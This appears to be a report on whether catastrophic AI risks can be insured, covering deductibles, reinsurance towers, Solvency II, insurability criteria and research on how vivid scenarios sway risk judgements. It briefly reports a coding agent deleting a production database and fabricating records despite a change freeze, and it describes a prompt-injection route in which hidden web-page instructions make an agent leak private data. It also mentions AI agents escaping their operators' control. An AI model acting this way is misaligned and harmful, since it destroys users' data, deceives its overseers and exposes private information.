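# Insuring Catastrophic AI Risks: Insurability, Imagined Scenarios and Underwriting

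## How insurance handles rare, very large losses

Insurance against catastrophic AI risks covers rare, very large losses that advanced artificial intelligence causes or helps to cause, such as those from a crippling cyberattack or a defect in one model that thousands of companies depend on. Insurers have almost no claims history for such events, but they have long experience with other rare disasters, such as earthquakes, nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, and are now applying the tools they built for those to AI. Underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms, usually starts from past losses. Without them, underwriters have to start from a description of what might happen, so their decisions depend a good deal on which events someone has thought to describe.

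### The contract and the pool

An insurance policy lets a buyer exchange the risk of a large loss for a small, certain payment. The buyer, or policyholder, pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to pay for defined losses up to a limit. The policyholder bears the first part of each loss, called the deductible. For example, a company with a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit above it would collect $3 million on a $4 million loss. On a $25 million loss, it would collect $10 million and bear the other $15 million.

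A deductible spares the insurer small claims and also reduces moral hazard, because the policyholder still bears part of each loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes moral hazard as the weaker incentive to take care once a risk has moved to an insurer, and he expects more of it as coverage limits rise.

Policies also differ in whose loss they cover. First-party cover pays for damage to the policyholder's own systems, data or operations. Liability cover pays when the policyholder harms someone else, who then sues. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) collects AI incidents of both kinds. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database and generated some 4,000 fake records despite instructions to freeze all changes, which was a first-party loss for the database's owner. Air Canada had a very small liability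 loss when it had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had described but that did not exist. Trout, the lead author of both works, is employed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. This hardly matters for the definitions, but it matters more for his and his co-authors' estimates of how much risk the market could carry.

An insurer can promise to pay claims because many separate losses add up to a fairly steady total. Suppose that 10,000 policyholders each face a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, and that no loss makes another more likely. The insurer expects 100 claims, or $10 million. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10 claims. In roughly 19 years out of 20, total claims will be between $8 million and $12 million. With only 100 policyholders, the insurer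 expects one claim, but in about one year in thirteen it will receive three or more, at least triple what it budgeted for.

For *n* policies that each have a probability *p* of a claim, the spread in the number of claims relative to the average is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). This spread shrinks as the pool grows and widens as the loss gets rarer, so an insurer that covers a 1-in-10,000 event needs about a hundred times as many policies as one that covers a 1-in-100 event for its claims to be as steady. An insurer can't build a pool that large for a risk that only a handful of companies run.

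All of this assumes that the losses are independent, which is one of several conditions a risk must meet before insurers call it insurable. If a single cause had a 1% chance each year of triggering all 10,000 claims at once, the average bill would still be $10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and the capital needed to cover it is expensive.

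### Layers and towers

Few insurers want to bear all of a very large risk, so insurers buy insurance of their own. Swiss Re's *The benefit of global diversification* calls reinsurance "insurance for insurers" and says the business relies on spreading risks across products and regions. A reinsurer can hold the risks of Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes on the same balance sheet because one does not cause the other.

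Excess of loss, a common form of reinsurance, pays only the part of a loss above a stated amount, up to a cap. *GIM8070*, a page in the British tax authority's insurance manual, gives the example of a contract for £20,000 in excess of £10,000. On a claim of £12,000, the reinsurer pays £2,000. On a claim of £35,000, it would pay the full £20,000, and the insurer would bear the other £15,000, which is the £10,000 it had agreed to keep plus the £5,000 beyond the reinsurer's cap.

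To cover larger losses, the insurer stacks contracts of this kind in what is called a tower. A companion page, *GIM8080*, describes a four-layer tower that covers losses up to £1 million. The last column below shows who would pay for a loss of £300,000.

| Layer | Part of the loss it covers | Share of a £300,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | £500,000 to £1 million | nothing |
| Third | £100,000 to £500,000 | £200,000 |
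| Second | £50,000 to £100,000 | £50,000 |
| First | £10,000 to £50,000 | £40,000 |
| Deductible | the first £10,000 | £10,000 |

Large companies buy their own cover in the same way, with one insurer responsible for the bottom layer of losses and others for the layers above it. The insurer on the bottom layer sees claims often enough to learn from them when setting its price, but one at the top may collect premiums for decades without paying a claim, and has little besides a model or a scenario for judging whether those premiums were high enough.

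Trout and colleagues sketch a tower for AI catastrophes in which private insurers supply the first layer and governments supply most of the capacity for the largest losses. They also suggest raising money through a mutual (an insurer owned by the companies it insures) and through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs. No such tower exists yet, and the proportions in their drawing are illustrative.

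### Probable maximum loss and the 99.5% rule

To decide how much risk to keep and how much to pass on, an insurer estimates how bad a year could get. The usual measure is the probable maximum loss, which is the loss the insurer expects to exceed in a year with only a small, stated probability, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 250. In symbols, if *L* is the year's loss and *p* is the chosen probability, it is the smallest *x* for which P(*L* > *x*) ≤ *p*. If an insurer's 1-in-100 figure is $400 million, it estimates a 1% chance that the year's losses will exceed that amount.

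The name is misleading because the figure is not a maximum. The figure would be the same whether losses in that worst 1% of years came to $410 million or $40 billion. A "1 in 100" year can also come well before a century has passed. If the probability stays constant, the chance of at least one such year in a decade is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

European law turns a measure of this kind into a capital requirement. The preamble to the Solvency II directive says that an insurer should hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next 12 months, so that ruin occurs in no more than one case in 200. The binding rule, Article 101, is reproduced in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the European insurance supervisor. It sets the requirement at the "value-at-risk" of the insurer's own funds, at 99.5% confidence over one year. Value-at-risk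 here applies the idea of probable maximum loss to the whole company, so it includes falling investments and operational failures as well as claims.

This capital is in addition to the money the insurer has already set aside for expected claims, according to *The Standard Formula*, a law firm's guide to the rules (Chaplin and Adams, 2024). In the pool of 10,000 independent policies, total claims would exceed about $12.7 million only once in 200 years, so the insurer would need $10 million for expected claims and a buffer of about $2.7 million. If its capital falls below the requirement, the supervisor can intervene. Below a second, much lower threshold, the British supervisor can close the company to new business (Chaplin and Adams, 2024).

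The rule has two gaps for AI. Article 101 covers "all quantifiable risks", so it leaves out a disaster that nobody has quantified. The 1 in 200 threshold is also not very demanding for very rare events. An insurer whose only exposure was a disaster with a 1 in 500 chance each year could pass the 99.5% test while holding no capital against it. Real insurers hold many risks, so such a disaster adds something to the total, but the size of its losses beyond the threshold still counts for little.

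The standard formula, which insurers use unless the supervisor has approved their own model, also has a fixed list of man-made catastrophes. According to Chaplin and Adams, the list covers motor liability, marine, aviation, fire, liability, and credit and surety. It has no heading for cyber or AI, so an AI disaster would presumably fall under liability. The Council of the European Union says amendments to the directive will apply from 30 January 2027, but it lists subjects such as reporting, supervision and sustainability risks.

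### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

To an insurer, a catastrophe is a low-probability event that costs roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Writers on AI policy often reserve the word for something far worse, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen. Trout and colleagues keep the insurers' usage and call the larger risks "societal-scale", with $50 billion as a rule-of-thumb boundary. The claim that insurers can handle catastrophic AI risk may therefore be true for a $500 million loss but badly wrong for one a hundred times larger.

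Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the US lost tens of billions of dollars in the 2024 outage that followed a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, about $150 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about $20 trillion in the Covid-19 pandemic. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for events like the CrowdStrike outage and virtually none for events like the attacks or the pandemic.

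The $50 billion boundary is imprecise. The same paper says that losses in the "low tens of billions" would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, so it is unclear whether insurers could bear losses between that level and $50 billion. The boundary is also a judgement about what the insurance trade can bear, made by a group that includes many people in that trade, and does not follow from any property of AI.

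### Which AI losses, and whose

Most AI losses so far have been small and ordinary, like the invented refund policy. Concern about very large losses centres on four kinds of event, which can overlap.

In cases of misuse, a person uses an AI system to attack computers or make a biological weapon. Such cyberattacks have already happened. Trout and colleagues cite a campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which Chinese state-backed attackers used its model Claude for espionage against dozens of targets and had it carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, can find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The evidence for biological misuse still consists of expert warnings. Trout and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic about AI insurance, concede that insurers will always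 struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

Infrastructure failure means the collapse of something like a power grid or a payment system. An attacker could bring it down, or an AI system that helps run it could malfunction. Many of the losses would fall on businesses that never bought or used AI.

A widely used model can also fail everywhere at once. Three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, account for over 80% of deployments by the count Trout and colleagues use. A defect in one provider's model would reach thousands of policyholders on the same day. Large numbers of AI agents could also fail together by reacting to one another, even if no single model is defective.

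Loss of control, the most disputed of the four, means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some experts warn that this could end in human extinction. No policy could pay out after that, as Trout and colleagues accept. Insurance could only apply to lesser events of the same kind, which both claimants and insurers survive.

The kind of company that buys the cover matters as much as the type of event. Companies that use AI or build products on someone else's model are numerous and varied, including banks, hospitals, law firms and software start-ups, so an insurer can pool their risks. It can also limit its exposure to correlated losses by capping or excluding those caused by a failure of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues confine most of their blueprint to this group for that reason.

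Only a few companies develop AI models, and one very bad loss at one of them could exceed all the premiums that the whole group would ever pay. Developers also face claims from third parties. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google, alleging that Google's AI search feature made up false statements that cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

A single defect in an AI model can cause losses for both its developer and the businesses that use it. Suppose a model starts to give wrong drug doses. A hospital that relies on it loses money while it shuts the system down, which is a first-party loss. Injured patients sue the hospital, which sues the developer, so both have liability losses. If the same happens at every hospital using the model, the claims may within weeks exhaust whatever layers of insurance the developer has, while each hospital's insurer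 is still handling what looks like a single claim.

Whether anyone can bear losses of that size, and on what terms, depends partly on how likely they are. For most of these events there is no record to consult, only descriptions, so it also matters how underwriters, buyers and officials judge the likelihood of events they have never seen.

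## Which AI losses meet the tests of insurability

An insurer may refuse to cover a loss even when it knows the probability quite well, for example because one claim would bankrupt the insurer or because the customer could cause the loss deliberately. Insurers therefore check a new kind of risk against a list of conditions. The standard list is the nine criteria in *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, a 1982 book by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re. An AI error that meets most of these criteria when it affects one company can fail several of them when it affects thousands of companies at once.

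### Berliner's nine criteria

Five of the criteria are actuarial: they concern how well an insurer can predict and absorb the losses. Losses should occur at random, or insurers will pay for events that customers planned or expected, such as a warehouse fire set by the owner to collect the insurance. The maximum possible loss should be one that the insurer can survive, because an insolvent insurer also can't fully pay customers whose claims are unrelated to the disaster. The average loss should be moderate, so that a single claim doesn't use up the premiums of the whole pool. Losses should also be frequent enough for the insurer to spread them over many similar customers and to estimate their probability, which it needs to set a reliable premium.

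The last actuarial criterion is that the customer should not know far more about the risk than the insurer does. Information asymmetry makes moral hazard harder to control, because the insurer can't see whether a customer has stopped taking care. It also leads to adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers buy the most cover. Suppose half of the companies using AI have expected losses of $10,000 a year, the other half have expected losses of $50,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. A premium of $30,000 would match the average expected loss, but many of the safer companies will refuse to pay three times their own. If they all leave, the insurer can expect to lose $20,000 a year on each remaining customer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, credits the economists George Akerlof,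 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz with formalising this problem in the 1970s. Their theory predicts that cover will shrink or disappear when sellers cannot check what buyers know.

Two more criteria concern the market. Premiums have to cover the expected claims and the insurer's costs, but customers also have to be able to afford them. Limits have to be high enough for the policy to be worth buying, or customers will still bear most of the loss after a disaster. These criteria are hard to meet together because the easiest way to make a policy cheaper is to lower its limit.

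The remaining two tests are about society and law. Cover should be consistent with public policy, so that insurance doesn't reward or encourage harmful conduct. The law should also permit it, so that neither side relies on a contract that a court won't enforce. Many countries, for instance, restrict insurance against regulatory fines.

None of the nine headings mentions independence between losses, although an insurance pool depends on it. CSIS deals with correlated losses under "maximum possible loss", because claims that arrive together add up to one very large loss.

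### A chatbot error, a shared defect and a biological attack

Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which cost it 812 Canadian dollars, according to CSIS. If the chatbot had made the same promise to 5,000 customers, it would have cost the airline about CAD 4 million. *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms* (Selby, 2024), a paper for the consultancy Privcore, rates errors that one company's AI tool repeats to many users as manageable for insurers.

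A defect in a foundation model would be harder to insure. For example, an update could cause the model to leave a required warning out of financial documents, and thousands of companies could publish them before anyone notices, even if each company loses little. Selby's most severe class of harm is similar, but it begins with an attacker tampering with the model at its developer, and the altered version reaches every company that uses it. He expects such an attack to produce millions of claims, perhaps hundreds of millions, and thinks it may not satisfy Berliner's criteria.

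In the biological case, someone uses an AI system to help make and release a pathogen after the developer's safeguards fail to stop them. The table below rates all three losses on the nine criteria. The assumed policyholders are the company running the chatbot in the first case, the many companies using the model in the second, and the developer in the third. The ratings are rough judgements, and an underwriter might reasonably move several by a step.

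| Criterion | Chatbot error at one company | Defect in a shared model | AI-enabled biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Met | Met | Strained: the attacker chooses when and how |
| Maximum possible loss | Met | Fails: claims arrive together | Fails: could reach pandemic scale |
| Average loss | Strained: amounts vary widely | Strained: no settled record | Fails: no record |
| Frequency | Increasingly met | Strained: few examples | Fails: no examples |
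| Information asymmetry | Strained | Strained | Fails: safeguards are hard to check |
| Affordable, adequate premium | Mostly met | Fails without a cap on total claims | Fails |
| Acceptable limit | Met | Strained | Fails: any private limit is tiny beside the harm |
| Public policy | Met | Met | Strained |
| Legal permissibility | Mostly met | Strained: unclear who is liable | Strained: causation is hard to prove |

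Randomness is a smaller obstacle to insuring the biological attack than attackers' ability to adapt. The attack is deliberate, but neither the developer nor the victims chose it, and insurers routinely cover the deliberate acts of strangers, such as burglary. Selby notes that cyberattackers constantly change their methods in response to defences. If the same holds for biological attacks, even a record of past attempts would soon go out of date.

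Whether an insurer pays also depends on the type of policy. A developer's liability insurer would probably pay only if the victims could show that the model made a real difference to the attack. A life insurer would usually owe death benefits whatever caused the outbreak. Some of the largest claims could therefore fall on insurers that never thought of themselves as covering AI.

CSIS compares the failure of a widely used model to terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents, three risks that private insurers have historically covered only with government support. A biological attack could be both terrorism and a pandemic.

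### The Geneva Association's assessment

The Geneva Association (2025), a think tank for the insurance industry, applied Berliner's criteria to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. As CSIS relays the result, generative AI failed three criteria outright, came under strain on five and had little trouble with one. The summary by Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. (CSIS's list of key judgements puts loss frequency in place of average loss, but its detailed account agrees with the original.)

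On maximum loss, the Geneva Association is concerned that faulty or malicious AI-written code could disrupt services on a massive scale. Errors in healthcare or finance could also become very expensive if they went uncorrected for a long time. On average loss, the association expects incidents such as misinformation campaigns and copyright fines to be unusually costly, and there is little history for calculating an average.

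CSIS illustrates the range of losses with Air Canada's CAD 812 refund, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. It attributes all four to the same failure, a system that confidently generates false content. This is unconvincing because criminals used AI to impersonate executives in the Arup case, and the Anthropic case was a copyright dispute. An insurer would not expect one average to describe losses from fraud, defamation, copyright and refunds, whether or not AI is involved. Losses from any one of these causes may vary much less.

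The evidence on information asymmetry is stronger. Companies often run proprietary systems and can modify them after buying a policy, so an insurer may end up covering a rather different system from the one it inspected. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found, according to CSIS, that their answers rested mostly on opinion because insurers collected little data on how customers used AI. Tomo Asaka, a manager at the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, says in the Geneva Association's report that insurers can often assess a company's cyber risk from public data, but that most of what they need to know about its AI is inside the company.

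The Geneva Association also surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries. Companies that had suffered severe AI failures were more willing to pay for cover, which the report takes as a warning of adverse selection. That may be right, but these companies may also have tightened their controls since, which could make them better risks than companies that have never thought about the problem. More than 90% of respondents wanted AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though the report advises caution about the second figure.

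The report describes its ratings as subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. A more serious weakness is that a single rating for all generative AI covers both a mistaken refund and a failure at thousands of companies. The report does separate generative AI from older systems built for narrow tasks such as prediction or classification, which it finds relatively insurable. It also expects generative AI losses to become frequent enough to analyse in the medium term. That is probably true of small losses, but an insurer could learn little from a thousand claims over chatbot errors about how often a defect in a shared model might hit all the model's customers.

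### What insurers say they cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each of 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items as of May 2026 to find out which risks insurers already accept. The threats come largely from catalogues that security specialists maintain. The insurance items are 14 AI products, six older lines of insurance such as cyber and directors' liability, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Leung, Zhang and colleagues declare no financial interest in the insurers they studied.

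Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to help find and check sources. A combination counted as affirmative cover if the policy material named the AI loss or described it clearly enough, and as an exclusion if it removed the loss from cover. It counted as silent cover if the policy neither named nor excluded the loss, so payment would depend on how a court or the insurer read the older wording. The coders found 243 cases of affirmative cover, 127 of silent cover and 91 exclusions. In the other 969, about two thirds of the total, the product was irrelevant to the threat or there was too little public evidence to decide.

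Leung and colleagues sorted the threats into four tiers. The first contains losses that several products explicitly cover, such as hallucination (a model's confident but false output), copyright infringement and model drift, in which a system loses accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from its training data. The second contains threats that mostly fall under silent cover, such as employees using AI tools without permission. The third contains losses that insurers actively exclude. An exclusion doesn't prove that a loss is uninsurable, since one company may sell cover for what another excludes.

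The fourth tier covers three risks outside conventional private insurance. The first is the "lethal trifecta", in which an AI agent has access to private data, reads untrusted material and can send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page and get the agent to send out the data. Leung and colleagues think the first remedy is to remove one of the three abilities, with insurance second. The second risk is "AI-washing", when a company misleads investors about its use of AI. Insurers have long excluded deliberate misstatements, so AI adds little new here. The third is dependence on a few foundation models, the only one of the three that Leung and colleagues consider a new kind of insurability problem.

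The paper tests these threats against a shortened version of Berliner's list, with six criteria, including a separate one for independence. Hallucination and model drift meet all six. Dependence on a few foundation models fails on independence and on a bounded maximum loss. It also fails on affordability, because a premium that covered the whole correlated loss would be more than customers would pay. It passes on moral hazard because customers don't control how the provider behaves. That rating seems generous, since customers do choose whether to keep a second provider ready, as the paper recommends. A company with full cover against its provider's failure would have less reason to pay for a backup.

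Hallucination can also move between tiers. Leung and colleagues treat it as largely independent across companies, which is reasonable if each error comes from a particular prompt or company's set-up. But if an update makes the model give everyone the same false answer, hallucination becomes the shared-model problem they place in the fourth tier.

The counts are based on what insurers claim in public. If a product page said that a policy covered hallucination, the coders recorded affirmative cover without seeing the contract, so the paper describes its total as an upper bound. The counts may also understate the effect of exclusions. The coders recorded one widely available exclusion as removing only three threats, although a literal reading of its wording could remove many more. The list of threats also contains several near-duplicates and only one entry for a systemic failure, so the number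 of covered threats is a poor measure of how much of the possible loss insurers would bear.

### What the incident records add

A companion study by the same group compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift had seven instances of affirmative cover but no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat, had only three instances of affirmative cover. Insurers may have first covered losses they could measure and write into a contract, whether or not those were the losses customers suffered most. Drift may also be under-recorded, since a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news.

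Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, used four databases of incidents and lawsuits in his 2026 paper "Understanding AI risk". According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he estimates that reported cases have grown by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database. The count doubles in about two years and eight months at the lower rate and in about 17 months at the higher rate. Eling warns that neither rate is an actuarial estimate of losses, because the counts also rise when more people use AI, journalists report more incidents or a database widens its coverage. To calculate a claim rate, an insurer would also need to know how many systems in use caused no incident.

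Eling considers some AI losses manageable for insurers, including operational errors with a clear cause and a limited cost, certain liability claims and AI-enabled cyber incidents. Failures that hit many organisations at once, losses for which responsibility is unclear and extreme events with little history are much harder to insure. His view agrees fairly well with how Leung and colleagues sort the risks. It is less independent of the Geneva Association's assessment, which he helped to write.

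Eling also argues that insurers should not treat AI as just another cyber risk. Cyber insurance mostly covers attacks from outside, but an AI system can cause losses without a security breach, through a bad prediction or a biased decision, and better security would not prevent those losses. He recommends narrow cover, conservative limits and scenario-based pricing.

### How limits, wording and law change insurability

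Insurability is therefore a matter of degree. If a policy has a $1 million limit and an AI error costs the customer $50 million, the insurer pays at most $1 million and the customer bears the other $49 million. A limit low enough to meet the criterion on maximum loss can therefore fail the one on acceptable cover. AI developers already have trouble getting enough cover. According to CSIS, OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

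A limit on each policy also does little to contain losses from a defect in a shared model. If 10,000 customers each have a $1 million limit, the insurer could still owe $10 billion. It could cap its total payments for any one model failure at, say, $500 million, but then each customer might receive only $50,000, which would make the policy close to worthless in the event that worried customers most.

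Insurers can use policy wording to bring a risk closer to meeting the criteria by excluding the part that fails them. The Geneva Association suggests that insurers could exclude deliberate misuse, such as intentional defamation, and still cover negligent or accidental harm. This helps with both the randomness and public policy criteria. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, add that insurance may encourage customers who intend no harm to use AI recklessly, a concern that no exclusion fully removes.

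Changes in the law can make the same loss easier or harder to insure. *The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025), a study of recent European Union legislation, finds that the new rules can help insurers assess AI risks but can also add legal uncertainty and worsen adverse selection and moral hazard. For example, a rule that presumes an AI system was defective would spare the parties a long dispute over causes. It would also help more claimants win, so an insurer's losses might become more predictable but also larger.

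Commercial contracts can also shift losses from AI developers to their customers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The cap makes OpenAI easier to insure, but it makes customers harder to insure because they bear any losses above it. Under those terms, a customer that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI and would have to look to its own insurer for the rest.

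### Extinction

Human extinction is uninsurable because it would leave no claimant to compensate, no court to hear a claim and no insurer to pay it. Better data, higher limits or a state guarantee would not change that. If a disaster bankrupted every insurer but left survivors, they could still bring claims, and a government could pay some of them.

Charging for the risk beforehand might still discourage people from taking it. AI developers already have a reason to avoid extinction, since they would die too, but each would bear only a tiny share of the harm and might keep a large share of the profit from taking the risk. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. According to CSIS, he expects the requirement, and insurers' checks before they sell cover, to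 force developers to invest more in safety.

An ordinary premium would not include the risk of extinction, however, because an insurer bases its price on the claims it expects to pay, and no one would be left to make a claim. Suppose one AI project has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing its insurer $1 billion, and another has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone but poses no other danger. Before the insurer adds its costs and profit, the annual premium would be $10 million for the first project and nothing for the second.

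Insurers' checks could still reduce the risk of extinction if the precautions that prevent survivable accidents also prevent an accident that would cause extinction. Better containment of AI agents might do both. But if the worst failure had its own causes and no smaller accidents gave warning of it, an insurer would have no financial reason to look for those causes.

A government could instead set the charge, in effect as a tax on risk, and spend the money on safety research or inspections before any catastrophe. Officials would first have to put a figure on the harm. At $1 million a life, well below the values American regulators use, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to $8 quadrillion, not counting future generations. If a project had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction in a year, the charge would be $8 billion. At one in a hundred million, it would be $80 million.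 Officials would have no record from which to judge which probability was closer, so the charge would depend almost entirely on whose judgement they trusted.

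## How vivid and abstract descriptions change judgements of rare disasters

People without statistics for an event tend to judge its probability by how easily they can think of examples. A disaster that was recently in the news, or described to them in detail, can therefore seem more likely than it is, while they may ignore an equally serious one they have never pictured. Both errors affect who buys insurance and what they insure against. Most of the evidence concerns students, homeowners and the general public, because researchers have run few experiments on professional insurers.

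### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this mental shortcut the availability heuristic. For example, someone might estimate the divorce rate by recalling divorces among their friends. The heuristic usually works because common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

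In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters and 47 chose third. This is presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The bias also appeared when each person judged a single letter, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce it.

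The choice of letters weakens this evidence a little. Most consonants are more common at the start of a word than in third place, but Tversky and Kahneman took their five letters from the eight that are exceptions. A participant who applied the general rule without trying to recall any words would have given the same wrong answers.

Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to industrial disasters. Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 people how many different committees of a given size could be formed from a group of ten. There are 45 possible committees of two and also 45 of eight, because each choice of two members leaves out a different eight. Participants thought there were far fewer large committees than small ones, and they underestimated the number at every size except two, probably because people extrapolate from the few combinations they can see at once. Many accidents happen only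 when several things go wrong together, and in a system with ten components, 120 different sets of three could fail. An analyst who can quickly picture six or seven of these sets may think there are few others.

Judgements about causes of death show a similar pattern. The Read the Sequences essay *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues. Disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, but participants thought the two killed about the same number. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. News coverage is an obvious explanation, since a murder is more likely to be reported than a death from a stroke.

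### Imagining an event that has not happened

People can't remember a kind of disaster that has never happened, so they have to imagine it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. The students who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory.

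Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine that a champion college football team would have a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined outcome, but this had no further effect. Carroll attributed the results to how easily the students could picture the event, rather than to the causes they found for it. The experiments don't fully separate the two, because a student who imagines Carter winning will probably think of some reasons without being asked.

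*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) lists half a dozen other studies with similar results. In one, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested believed more strongly that it could happen to them. In another, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later, so imagining something can also affect real purchases.

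Sherman and colleagues asked participants to imagine catching a disease. Doing so made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely when they were hard to picture.

Some AI disasters may be hard to picture in this way. Most people can imagine a hospital whose computers have stopped working, but far fewer can imagine how a group of AI agents might escape their operators' control over several months. A company director who tries and fails to imagine this may end up less worried than before. If so, a short, concrete account of how control was lost would work better than asking directors to imagine it.

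### When part of a risk seems larger than the whole

In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found that people would pay more for flight insurance covering death from terrorism than for insurance covering death from any cause. This is inconsistent, because the any-cause policy pays whenever the terrorism policy would, and also pays after engine failures, storms and pilot errors.

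Every death from terrorism (*T*) is also a death from any cause (*D*), so P(*T*) ≤ P(*D*). Suppose that the chance of dying on a flight is 1 in 10 million from terrorism and 4 in 10 million from everything else. With a payout of $100,000, the terrorism policy is worth one cent in expected claims and the any-cause policy five cents. Different probabilities would change these amounts but could never make the terrorism policy worth more than the any-cause policy. This holds even if a traveller's family would need the money more after a terrorist attack, because the any-cause policy would pay them then too.

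The natural explanation is that "terrorism" brings a specific event to mind and "any cause" does not. A traveller might also suspect that an "any cause" policy excludes terrorism in the small print, and pay extra for a policy that names it. A company might prefer affirmative cover for AI losses to silent cover under an older policy for the same reason. But this is a doubt about whether the insurer will pay, not about how likely the event is.

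The choices in these experiments were hypothetical. Johnson and colleagues thought examples from insurance markets pointed to the same errors in real purchases, but property insurance offers some evidence against this view. Kunreuther and Pauly report in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* that 93% of American homeowners' policies in 1995 covered all causes of damage except those specifically excluded. They think buyers will pay considerably more for this breadth because it brings them close to certainty. Mortgage lenders also demanded it, so the figure does not show what homeowners would have chosen on their own. Still, people who can compare a broad policy with a narrow one are probably less likely to pay more for the narrow one.

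Support theory offers a general account of such errors. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In the theory's basic formula, the judged probability of a hypothesis *H* against an alternative *A* is

P(*H*, *A*) = s(*H*) / [s(*H*) + s(*A*)]

where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Listing the components of a hypothesis, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind.

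For example, an executive may consider whether AI will cause a billion-dollar loss next year. If the support for "yes" is 2 and the support for "no" is 8, the judged probability is 2/10, or 20%. Someone then replaces "an AI loss" with "a cyberattack using AI, a defect in a widely used model, or an AI failure in a power grid". If these three components have support of 2, 1 and 1, the judged probability rises to 4/12, or about 33%, although the executive has learned nothing new. Listing reasons why no such loss might happen would have the opposite effect. If the list raised the support for "no" from 8 to 12, the original 20% would fall to 2/14, or about 14%.

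These judgements break the addition rule, under which the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events will occur is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose someone judges three mutually exclusive disasters to have probabilities of 3%, 2% and 2%, but puts the chance of "any of these disasters" at 4%. Based on those judgements, they would pay $3, $2 and $2 for separate $100 policies on the three disasters, and sell a single $100 policy covering all three for $4. Someone who took the other side of these trades would keep $3 whatever happened, because the payouts would cancel out.

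Tversky and Koehler tested whether people give higher estimates because they take the mention of an item as a hint that it is important. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A random digit gives no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The excess was larger for probabilities than for frequencies. A planner might therefore get more consistent answers by asking how many companies out of 1,000 would suffer a loss than by asking for the probability of a loss at one company.

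The disasters in a real list can also overlap. An attacker who uses AI to shut down a power grid has carried out a cyberattack and caused an infrastructure failure. The separate probabilities should then add up to more than the probability of the whole, because adding them counts some disasters twice.

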